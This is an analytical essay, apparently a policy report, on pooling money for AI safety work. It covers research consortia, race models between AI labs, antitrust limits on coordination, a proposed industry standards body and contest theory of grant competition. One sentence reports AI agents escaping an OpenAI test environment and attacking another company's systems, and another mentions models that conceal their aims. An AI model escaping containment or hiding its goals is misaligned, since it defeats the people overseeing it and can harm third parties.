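In 1987, 14 American chip makers and the US government founded SEMATECH, a consortium to improve semiconductor manufacturing. It spent about $200 million a year, half of it from the government. In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow used SEMATECH to test two explanations of what consortia do. One is that they commit members to widely useful research that each had been neglecting, in which case the members' total research spending should have risen. The other is that they mainly keep members from duplicating one another's work, which should have reduced that spending.

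SEMATECH's members cut their research spending by around $300 million a year, or roughly 9%, compared with other American chip makers. That is more than SEMATECH's entire budget, so total spending on chip research probably fell even though the government was adding money.

This result is only partly reassuring for an AI pool. The chip makers did not put everything they saved into other research, as a lab would if it used a pool to free up money for building stronger models. But a safety pool that led labs to cut their own safety work by more than the pool spent would be a poor use of money, unless the lost work was duplicated. Spending figures don't show whether it was, and the companies that chose to join SEMATECH might have cut their research spending anyway.

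In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara studied about 145 government-sponsored consortia in Japan, counting the patents members took out in the target technology before, during and after each project. Consortia did better when their members had more to learn from one another and when they focused on basic research. They did somewhat worse when members competed directly in the same product market, though the evidence for this was weaker. Their earlier paper, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998), found that companies that joined consortia often also spent more on their own research, whereas SEMATECH's members spent less.

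AI labs fit the first condition well, since they build similar systems and could use one another's findings almost at once, but they fit the condition on competition poorly. The pools differ in how much basic research they support. The Alignment Project funds some work on general questions about how to control AI systems, while the first round of the AI Safety Fund paid for tests of models already on sale. If the Japanese pattern held for AI, the Alignment Project would be the better candidate for joint funding. However, patents are a crude measure for a field that mostly publishes its results freely, and the Japanese projects aimed at commercial technology.

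American nuclear operators, unlike chip makers or Japanese manufacturers, stood to lose their whole industry through one competitor's mistake. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and paid for it through membership dues. Its teams inspect every member's plants, grade them and circulate lessons from mishaps. The chief executives learn one another's grades, but the public does not. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because another accident anywhere could have turned the public and regulators against every reactor in the country.

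Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators also share the cost when the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible operator's own insurance. A mutual insurer owned by the operators takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs the other operators money, which gives them a direct reason to pay for its improvement.

Even so, pressure from other operators had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but little changed. In 1987, the federal regulator found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant down. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's leadership left the following year. Rees's account suggests that INPO worked as well as it did because a regulator with the power to close plants backed it.

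AI labs have no such regulator in the United States, and no law makes Google pay for an accident at OpenAI. The compulsory mutual insurance discussed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* would make labs pay for each other's accidents. A bigger difference is that most American utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so one could teach another to run a reactor safely without losing customers. A lab that helps a rival may lose customers if the rival can then release a model a month earlier.

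### Whether cheaper safety makes the race safer

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built one of the first formal models of a race between AI labs in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its system causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If a rival wins safely, a team still gets part of the prize, but that part shrinks as enmity between the teams grows.

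When two teams know each other's capability, the leader makes its system as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it by cutting corners. That gives a simple rule:

winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, meaning that a team considers losing as bad as a disaster, the winner's system is safe 30% of the time. If each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, enmity is 0.5 and the figure rises to 60%. A smaller lead makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams can too. The danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is close behind has a reason to take risks.

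The original model has no separate parameter for how much capability a team gives up for each unit of safety, but one is easy to add. If a pool's research halves that amount, the runner-up has to give up twice as much safety to overtake the leader. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader can therefore raise its safety from 30% to 60%.

The benefit disappears if the research also helps the runner-up catch up. This can happen when a study of how models reason also helps labs train better ones. If the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the winner's safety falls to 20%, which is lower than before the pool existed. A pool can reduce this risk by favouring research that does little for capability. It can also limit its meetings to safety topics, so that contributors don't learn how far along their rivals are.

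In that model a lab's capability is fixed, so it can't respond to safer methods by building something more powerful. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe allow for that response in *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (2022). Their labs divide resources between safety and performance, and a more powerful system needs more safety work to stay equally safe. When a discovery makes safety easier, a lab can keep its performance and lower its risk, or accept the same risk and pursue more performance, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

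A hypothetical race shows that this can cancel the whole gain. Two equal labs each choose a speed, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined speed. Each unit of the winner's speed adds one percentage point to the chance that its system causes a disaster. A lab gets the prize only if it wins without a disaster. Both settle at a speed of about 33, where each has a one-half chance of winning and a two-thirds chance that its system is safe if it wins, so each gets a third of the prize on average. If one lab sped up to 40 or slowed down to 25 while the other stayed at 33, it would get slightly less.

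Now the pool pays for research that halves the danger at any given speed. If the labs stayed at a speed of 33, the chance of disaster would drop from 33% to 17%. But the research also makes 67 the best speed for both labs, about twice as fast as before, which brings the chance of disaster back to 33%.

How much of the gain survives depends on what else holds the labs back.

| What limits speed | Chance of disaster before the research | Chance of disaster after it |
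|---|---|---|
| Only the fear of disaster | 33% | 33% |
| Each unit of speed also costs 0.5% of the prize | 20% | 14% |
| A fixed limit at the old speed of 33 | 33% | 17% |

The fixed limit on speed could be a shortage of chips or electricity, a law, or an agreement between the labs. Under such a limit, the labs have to use the whole gain for safety, whereas they use only part of it for safety if they can go faster by paying more.

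The effect of safety research also depends on the kind of danger it addresses. Suppose that, besides the danger from speed, there is a 30% chance of disaster however slowly the labs go, perhaps because nobody knows how to detect a model that conceals its aims. The total risk in the invented race is then 53%. Research that halves this fixed danger to 15% lowers the total to 43%, so two thirds of the improvement remains. Funders who want their work to still reduce risk after the labs react should look for dangers of this kind, though in practice few dangers are wholly independent of speed.

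If each lab values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the chance of disaster is 20% instead of 33%, both before and after the research. A pool that made the labs less hostile could therefore lower the risk even if its research didn't, which is a reason to care about who takes part. But there is no good evidence yet that paying into the same fund makes rival labs less hostile.

Newer models do little to settle this question. In the model by Trager and his colleagues, each lab chooses its safety effort and its speed together, but labs don't do this in Gan's model of competing labs or in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

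The labs' behaviour in late 2026 suggests that the worry about safety research speeding up development is more than theoretical. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies pointed to their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short on safety. Anthropic also delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. A lab that waits until its safeguards are good enough will wait less if a pool supplies better ones. It may then release its model earlier, with the same level of safety it would have reached anyway. That might still be better than releasing the model without the safeguards, so the pool's effect depends on whether the lab would keep to its own safety standard.

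### What US law allows labs to do together

An agreement between labs to limit their speed would preserve more of the gain from safety research, but such agreements are also among the most suspect under antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

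Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because companies feared that joint research might expose them to antitrust lawsuits. In 1993 it extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

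The 1984 law's protection doesn't cover agreements that restrict how a partner sells its products, or exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that the research doesn't need. It also generally doesn't let partners stop one another from doing other research. A biosecurity test that four labs pay for jointly fits the statute well, but an agreement among them to delay their next models does not. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that opponents could describe such a delay as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, and that the law would give only partial protection.

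Much safety work lies between those two cases. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats that statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, incidents and defences. The statement is less useful as a guide to sharing release dates, training investment or the capabilities of unreleased models. A joint safety test can also raise antitrust problems if passing it becomes a condition for release, since the labs that wrote the test would influence when a rival may sell its product.

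In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including joint ventures, which they had last issued in 2000. A public consultation on new guidelines closed in May 2026 without producing a replacement, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies were still revising the guidelines in July.

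Antitrust officials have some evidence for their suspicion. In *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (2014), Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts looked for cartels using the filings that companies make under the 1984 act. They reasoned that partners should gain market share if joint research lowered their costs, but lose it to companies outside the venture if they used their meetings to agree on higher prices or lower output. They therefore treated a falling market share as a sign of collusion.

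The economists found that sign of collusion where direct competitors belonged to several research ventures together. Ventures between companies that didn't compete looked efficient. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI resemble the first group because they pay into both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project and, with Google, founded the Frontier Model Forum. The resemblance doesn't show that they collude, and paying into a government-run pool gives them far fewer chances to talk than a joint laboratory would. The study also covers ordinary product markets, where lower output harms customers, but some people would welcome lower output of dangerous AI models.

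Rivals can also cooperate to hold safety back. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American car makers, alleging that they had used a joint research and patent-sharing agreement to delay exhaust controls. The companies settled without admitting the charge. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. In both cases, cleaner cars would have cost more to make and customers were unlikely to cover the difference, so each maker was better off if nobody went first. Labs could have the same motive to hold back any safeguard that makes a model slower or less useful.

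### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

All of these questions apply to a September 2026 plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a body that would set safety standards for the most capable models. The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three had discussed it before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slower pace on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). If the labs also pay for the body, it would work much like a shared pool, except that the money would mainly fund rules and checks instead of grants.

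The planned body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is modeled on FINRA, which writes rules for American brokerage firms and disciplines those that break them. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for standards on testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, and the law requires most brokers to join, but the labs' body would have no government oversight. Nobody has explained what it could do to a lab that broke its rules. INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests this could be a serious weakness.

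Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. In the Chinese report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 writes that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. By this account, the labs turned to self-regulation because it was the only option left.

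Amodei's case for coordination is that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors and safety research isn't keeping pace, according to Holland & Knight. His main recent example was from July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and hundreds of them attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He proposed starting with independent evaluators inside each lab, which a lab can arrange alone. Later steps require rivals to act together, since a lab that slows down by itself may only give up its lead.

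Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. The two disagree less than they seem to if Lehane meant talks about safety methods and Amodei also meant talks about the pace of development. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

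Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, called the arrangement a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs safeguards but objects to a few dominant companies writing them. He compares the plan to the regulation of credit ratings. In 1975, American regulators approved three rating agencies and never published the criteria for other firms to qualify. There were still only three 25 years later, he writes, and they went on to give top grades to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. He also cites the European car makers that won an antitrust exemption in 1985 by arguing that they needed to control who sold and repaired their vehicles because these were complex and safety-critical.

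Gomez's comparison with rating agencies fits the plan to certify auditors better than the plan for safety tests. An auditor that the authority turns away may have no other way into the business, while a company can still choose whether to follow a published test. Cohere has its own interest, because it competes with the three labs and might have to meet standards they wrote. But its objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because a test that costs $10 million to pass is a minor expense for Google and a large one for a new company, even if its designers cared only about safety.

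The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made a similar point three days after Amodei's essay. Giving what he said was a personal opinion and naming no company, he argued that labs that ask for regulation are asking for barriers to keep challengers out, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when they also request an antitrust exemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that a month earlier he had described competition between model developers as "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new models appearing almost weekly. He treated the rapid releases as a sign of a healthy market, while Amodei sees that pace as the danger.

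Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, and Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust work under the previous administration, also opposed an exemption, according to Mondaq. Kanter said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The department's current antitrust head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any lab that had a specific concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

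Most antitrust specialists seem to prefer official guidance to an antitrust exemption for AI labs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them in November whether labs that agree to slow down need special protection. Most rejected an exemption but would welcome guidance such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One panelist objected even to weighing safety against competition, because the Supreme Court has arguably ruled that out. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

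However, a letter from the Justice Department would not stop private lawsuits, and one followed within days of Amodei's essay. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Even if the suit fails, cautious company lawyers now have a reason to keep the labs from discussing timing at all.

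The 1984 act might help the authority a little. Congress extended it in 2004 to standards bodies that have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and decisions by consensus. A body that three labs design for themselves would have to open up considerably to qualify. The extension also protects only the standards body, not the participating companies, which have the most to fear from a lawsuit.

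Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that the three labs could run a successful cartel, because the companies compete too hard and Zuckerberg wants no part of one. If the three slowed down while Meta and the developers of freely downloadable models did not, they would lose customers, the pattern that Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts looked for. That makes a profitable cartel less plausible, and it also means that an agreement between the three labs might do little to slow the race.

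The most important detail is therefore membership, which was undecided in September. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably avoid the first round of evaluations, though they could be subject to the standards once their models became capable enough. The planners also hadn't decided whether the authority would run tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's existing centre for testing AI models.

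The three labs hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Coverage up to early December describes no launch, budget or list of members. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei asked for more than self-regulation, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed his plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.

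A separate White House accord is further along. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord includes Meta, which the Standards Authority may not, but the commitments cover monitoring and internal controls and set no limit on the speed of development. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to consider such a limit, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one.

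## How applicants compete for shares of a pool

Before a pool pays them anything, research and advocacy groups have to design a project, find partners, draw up a budget and write a proposal, and most of them then get nothing. Economists call this a contest, a competition in which everyone spends effort or money trying to win and only some succeed. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón counts grants among the standard examples, along with lawsuits, lobbying and election campaigns.

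### What ten groups spend on a $1 million grant

Gordon Tullock proposed the usual model in 1980. An applicant's chance of winning is its share of everyone's effort, with staff time converted into money. A group that puts in $20,000 when all the applicants together put in $100,000 has a 20% chance. If the prize is worth *V*, a group spends *x* and its rivals spend *R* in total, the group ends up on average with:

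*V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *R*) − *x*

Another dollar of effort raises its chance of winning by *R* ÷ (*x* + *R*)². The group should therefore keep spending as long as *V* × *R* ÷ (*x* + *R*)² is above 1. When *n* equal applicants have all reached that limit, *R* is (*n* − 1)*x*, which gives:

each applicant's spending = *V*(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*²

total spending = *V*(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

When ten groups compete for a $1 million grant, each spends $90,000, for a total of $900,000. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth $100,000 on average, so it expects to come out only $10,000 ahead. No group can do better by changing only its own spending. If the other nine stay at $90,000, a group that cuts its spending to $50,000 or raises it to $130,000 expects to gain a little over $8,000.

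All ten would be better off if they agreed to spend $9,000 each, because their chances would stay the same and together they would save $810,000. But then any one could gain by spending far more. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* describes the same problem with the number of proposals scientists submit. The number submitted to the US National Science Foundation rose by 40% after 2001, while the success rate fell from 27% in 2002 to between 20% and 22% from 2004 to 2008. The extra proposals took time to write and review but did not increase the budget.

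### When the winner's work helps the losers

The winner of a safety grant has to spend the money on research, and if the winner publishes the results, the other applicants can use them too. The discussion so far has left this out by treating the grant like a cash prize that benefits only the winner.

Suppose the research is worth *B* to every group, whoever does it. The winner also gets a private stake, *S*, which includes jobs for its staff and a better reputation for the next round. Since a group gets *B* whether it wins or loses, only *S* gives it a reason to compete, so *S* replaces *V* in the formulas. If *S* is $200,000, each group spends $18,000 and total spending falls from $900,000 to $180,000, even if *B* is many millions of dollars.

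A pool needs applicants to have some private stake. If *S* were zero, each group would prefer to let another write the proposal, and applicants would free ride as contributors do.

Groups often disagree about which work is worth doing. If each thinks a rival's approach is worse than its own by *D*, a loser gets only *B* − *D*. Winning is then worth *S* + *D* more than losing, so groups put in still more effort. In the table, *S* is $200,000 in every row except the first, and *D* is $300,000 wherever groups disagree.

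| How the ten groups see one another's work | Each spends | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner gets anything from the $1 million grant | $90,000 | $900,000 |
| Everyone benefits equally, whoever does the work | $18,000 | $180,000 |
| Two camps of five, each of which thinks the other camp's approach is worse | $33,000 | $330,000 |
| Every group thinks every rival's approach is worse | $45,000 | $450,000 |

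If *D* were $800,000, spending would be back at $900,000, although everyone could use the published results.

On this model, groups that agree on aims and don't badly need the grant should find it fairly easy to share drafts, apply together or let the best-placed group apply alone. But two groups with identical aims will still compete hard if each needs the money to pay its staff.

Groups that dispute one another's aims are likely to spend more. An advocacy group that wants to halt the training of more powerful models might think that a grant for voluntary company standards does more harm than good, which would make *D* larger than *B*. It may also decide that discrediting the rival's approach is a better use of its time than improving its own proposal. Corchón notes that effort in a contest can include sabotage.

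Contest theory has for decades included models in which losers care who wins. Linster (1993), in *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior*, showed that Tullock's private prize and a prize that benefits everyone are both special cases of one model. Boosey and Brown (2021), in *Contests with Network Externalities*, ran a laboratory experiment with groups of six people. They linked some or all of the people in each group, so that one player's win helped, harmed or had no effect on the players linked to the winner. People generally spent less when a rival's win helped them and more when it harmed them, as the theory predicts.

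They also tended to spend more than the model predicts, which is common in contest experiments. Boosey and Brown attribute this partly to the pleasure of winning. When every player had the same number of links, players overspent much less if the winner helped the others. The players were individuals with no history together, competing for money. Nobody appears to have measured *S* or *D* for AI safety groups, whose staff may have worked together or argued in public for years.

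### How many apply and what it costs them

Most applicants to AI safety pools receive no funding. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the first round of the Alignment Project drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The project shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications and 59% of the shortlist. The Frontier Model Forum chose the latest 11 recipients of the AI Safety Fund from over 100 proposals, a success rate of under 11%.

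Neither pool has published what its applicants spent, so the best evidence comes from medical research. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed researchers who had applied to Australia's main medical funder in March 2012. The average proposal took 34 working days. All 3,727 proposals therefore took about 550 working years, worth AU$66 million in salaries, or 14% of the AU$458 million the funder had to give. With about five proposals for every grant, the simple model predicts that applicants would spend about 80% of the available funding if winning were worth the full grant to them.

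*The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found much the same at two British research councils. Applying and reviewing cost 13% of the money awarded, and applicants bore 89% of that cost. With a success rate of 23%, the simple model would predict that applicants alone spend 77% of the money awarded. Only 11% of the people approached responded, and busy researchers may have been the least likely to respond.

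The British figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of applying to the Alignment Project. An application in that survey cost about 3% of the amount requested. If the Alignment Project's 60 projects shared the full £27 million, the average award was £450,000, and 800 full applications for that amount would cost about £10 million, or 38% of the total funding. But the institute asked only the 101 shortlisted applicants for full proposals. If a first-stage application took a quarter of the work of a full one, as Herbert and colleagues assume for a short expression of interest, the cost drops to about £4 million, or 14%.

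The saving could easily be smaller. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) report in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* that applicants' total workload hardly fell when two divisions of the US National Science Foundation switched to a two-stage competition in 2012. The foundation later abandoned the two-stage format.

### Why groups spend less than the simple model predicts

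One likely reason is that the private stake is much smaller than the grant. If the model is otherwise right, the Australian figures imply a stake of about 18 cents per dollar of grant money, close to the 20 cents assumed in the example. But the same figures would fit a contest in which applicants value the whole grant and luck matters more.

Corchón's survey includes a version of the model with a parameter, ε, for how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. When ε is 1, the model is Tullock's basic contest, and when ε is 0, the winner is chosen at random. Each applicant spends ε times as much as in the basic contest. Spending is therefore the same when ε is 0.18 and the whole grant is at stake as when ε is 1 and 18% of the grant is at stake, so a researcher who knows only total spending can't tell which case applies.

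There is direct evidence that luck affects which proposals are funded. In Herbert and colleagues' sample, proposals that took longer to prepare were no more likely to succeed. Herbert and colleagues also compared 174 pairs of proposals, each pair from the same researcher, with one accepted and one rejected. The funder accepted the proposal that the researcher considered better in only 82 pairs, slightly fewer than the 87 expected by chance.

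von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, found no link between time and success among astronomers and psychologists either. An average proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and co-investigators another 55. Academics who wrote more proposals did receive more money, which gives each of them a reason to keep adding to the pile. None of these surveys can rule out that researchers with weaker ideas spend longer trying to rescue them.

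People spend 34 days on a proposal, even though extra time seems to achieve little. Herbert and colleagues blamed the forms. A full application ran to between 80 and 120 pages, of which nine held the main scientific information, and they argued that the funder could shorten it without harming the review. The funder cut the application in half in 2014, but Gross and Bergstrom report that researchers then spent more time on their proposals. This suggests that effort depends on the value and number of grants rather than the length of the form. Gross and Bergstrom present the increase as an anecdote, since there was no comparison group still applying under the old rules.

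Applicants to a smaller Australian scheme for health services research spent less time on proposals, but the smaller grants could account for the whole difference, so the scheme may not contradict these findings. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* reports that applicants needed only about seven days for a short proposal. It gives median budgets of AU$60,000 to AU$75,000, whereas the main funder's grants averaged over AU$600,000. Applicants to the smaller scheme therefore spent about a fifth of the time on grants roughly a ninth of the size.

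The value of another dollar may also fall as a grant gets larger. A small team that needs $200,000 to survive will work hard for it, but it won't necessarily work five times as hard for $1 million. *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson et al., 2018) uses this idea to reconcile overspending in laboratory contests, where the prizes are small, with modest spending on large prizes outside the laboratory. It also argues that a bigger fund can reduce effort in contests over shares of public funds. *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest* (Leppälä, 2021) shows that contests with several winners can explain low measured spending relative to the prize, although they raise total effort.

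Overconfidence can push spending up. In the first example, each of the ten groups expected to gain only $10,000, so a fixed application cost of $15,000 would keep some of them from applying. A group that overrates its chances may apply anyway. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that greater overconfidence always increases the number of entrants. Mild overconfidence in a large field also raises everyone's effort, but extreme overconfidence in a small field lowers it because players think they can win without trying very hard.

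### How much of the effort goes to waste

Valuing proposal-writing time at researchers' salaries may understate the loss if the people writing proposals do the most valuable research. Gross and Bergstrom instead measure the loss as research not done. In their model, researchers with better ideas need less effort to write a convincing proposal. Proposals therefore help the allocator find the better projects, but writing them takes time away from research.

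As the share of successful applicants falls, the average funded project improves, but the wasted effort eventually grows faster. In the extreme case, with perfect reviewers and a single grant for a large field, applicants give up as much science to write proposals as the grant makes possible. Reviewers who make mistakes reduce the waste, because a researcher with an excellent project gains less from polishing the proposal.

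Gross and Bergstrom also add a private reward for winning, such as promotion or prestige. This reward makes all applicants work harder on their proposals without changing which projects win, so the extra effort is wasted. If the reward is large and grants are few, the whole competition can leave science worse off. The numbers in their examples are illustrative, so the model doesn't show that any actual pool has reached that point. But it suggests that applicants waste more effort competing for grants that greatly increase a group's standing than for grants that only pay for the work.

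Some of the effort is useful even when the proposal fails. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) cites a survey in which scientists said that 38% of the time they spent on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. Myers also analysed the plans of 2,640 American professors, who expected to spend an average of seven hours a week on fundraising and about 20 on research over the next five years. Those who expected to do more fundraising did not expect to do measurably less research, whereas 10% more time on teaching and other duties was associated with nearly 3% less time on research.

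Myers thinks this happens because writing a proposal improves the idea and makes further research on it more worthwhile. But the professors were predicting how they would spend their own time, and only about 3% of those invited completed the survey. In his simple model, a contest is better than handing out the money at random if each hour of proposal work benefits society more than it burdens the applicant.

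Competing for a grant can also lead researchers to cooperate. In Pollitt and colleagues' survey, 85% of applicants said applying had helped them develop new collaborations, and 80% said it had sharpened their thinking. Meeting the expectations of their role was a benefit for 79%, which helps the applicant but does little for science. The Alignment Project rejected 41 shortlisted teams, but the institute's staff had already helped them improve their plans and budgets, which they could take to another funder.

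Advocacy groups probably get less out of a failed proposal than university teams do, because a plan to amend a bill is useless after the vote, while a team can pursue the same research question the next year. *Reforming competitive global public health funding* argues that global public health organisations can rarely reuse a rejected proposal. It adds that the burden of applying is greatest for small and new organisations, which have to learn each funder's rules and take senior staff away from other work. A contest may therefore favour groups that can withstand a rejection, regardless of the quality of their ideas.

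### Asking for too much from a common budget

A group that expects to receive money also has to decide how much to request. In *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (1981), Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen explained why legislators who share a budget ask for projects that are too big. A legislator's district gets the whole benefit of a local project but pays only its share of the taxes, and legislators tend to approve one another's requests.

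Recipients that share a pool can be tempted to request things they wouldn't buy with their own money. Suppose one of ten long-standing recipients could use $100,000 of extra computing time, which it values at $30,000. If the cost comes equally out of all ten groups' future grants, its own share is $10,000, so it gains $20,000 by asking. If all ten do this, each gives up $100,000 in future grants for something worth $30,000. More recipients make the problem worse, because each bears a smaller share of the cost of what it requests. Political scientists call this the law of 1/*n*.

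Tests of the law on actual governments have given mixed results. Reza Baqir's *Districting and Government Overspending* (2002) found that American cities with larger councils spent more, though the effect was smaller where the mayor had strong powers. Per Pettersson-Lidbom's *Does the Size of the Legislature Affect the Size of Government?* (2012) found the opposite in Finland and Sweden, where each additional council member reduced spending by about 0.5%. Laws in both countries set the size of local councils by population, so he could compare otherwise similar places on either side of a cut-off. Danilo Freire and colleagues reviewed 30 studies in *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending* (2023) and found no robust effect in either direction.

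Overclaiming is probably a smaller problem in the AI pools than in a legislature. Legislators vote on their own projects, whereas an allocator can refuse a padded budget, and a group with a one-in-ten chance of funding takes a risk by asking for too much. Groups are more tempted to overclaim once they are on a shortlist or expect a renewal. When a pool has a fixed sum, padding reduces the number of awards. If a budget is just enough for 60 projects and every recipient gets 10% more than it needs, the money runs out five or six projects early.

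### Fundraising races

Groups also compete for donors outside any pool. Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Charitable Giving and "Excessive" Fundraising* (1982) describes how this competition can drive up spending on fundraising. A charity's appeal brings in some gifts that would otherwise have gone to its rivals, so the rivals have to advertise too. New charities join in as long as an appeal brings in more than it costs, and a growing share of the gifts goes to pay for appeals. Donors may dislike this, but a charity that cuts back alone loses gifts to the others.

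Gani Aldashev and Thierry Verdier applied the idea to development organisations in *Goodwill Bazaar* (2010). In their model, an organisation divides its time between fundraising and its projects, so competition for donations leaves less time for the projects. When donors give a fixed total, there can be too many organisations or too few, depending on how efficiently the organisations raise money.

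The evidence for a destructive fundraising race is weak. The American charities that Andreoni and Payne studied lost more than $5 in gifts for every dollar they cut from fundraising. If they had been competing as hard as they could, the last dollar they spent should have brought in little more than a dollar. But some of the lost gifts may have gone to other charities, in which case each fundraising dollar raised less for charities as a whole.

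In *Lift and Shift* (2022), Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm found that major disaster appeals increased total giving. The appeals changed when other charities received some gifts, but those charities did not lose the gifts overall. By contrast, the total in a pool's grant round is usually fixed before anyone applies, so a better proposal only changes who gets the money.

In Tullock's model, replacing many appeals with one application to a pool doesn't reduce the total that groups spend competing for grants. If ten groups compete for one $200,000 grant from each of five foundations, they spend $900,000 in total, the same as they would spend competing for a single $1 million grant from a pool. The pool saves them only the fixed costs of dealing with five funders instead of one, such as learning five sets of rules and writing five reports.

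Pooling can increase competition. If each of the five foundations had received applications from only two groups, the ten groups would have spent $500,000 in total. When the foundations combine their money into one grant and all ten groups compete for it, total spending rises to $900,000 because each group has nine rivals instead of one.

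## How a common funder changes coalitions of advocacy groups

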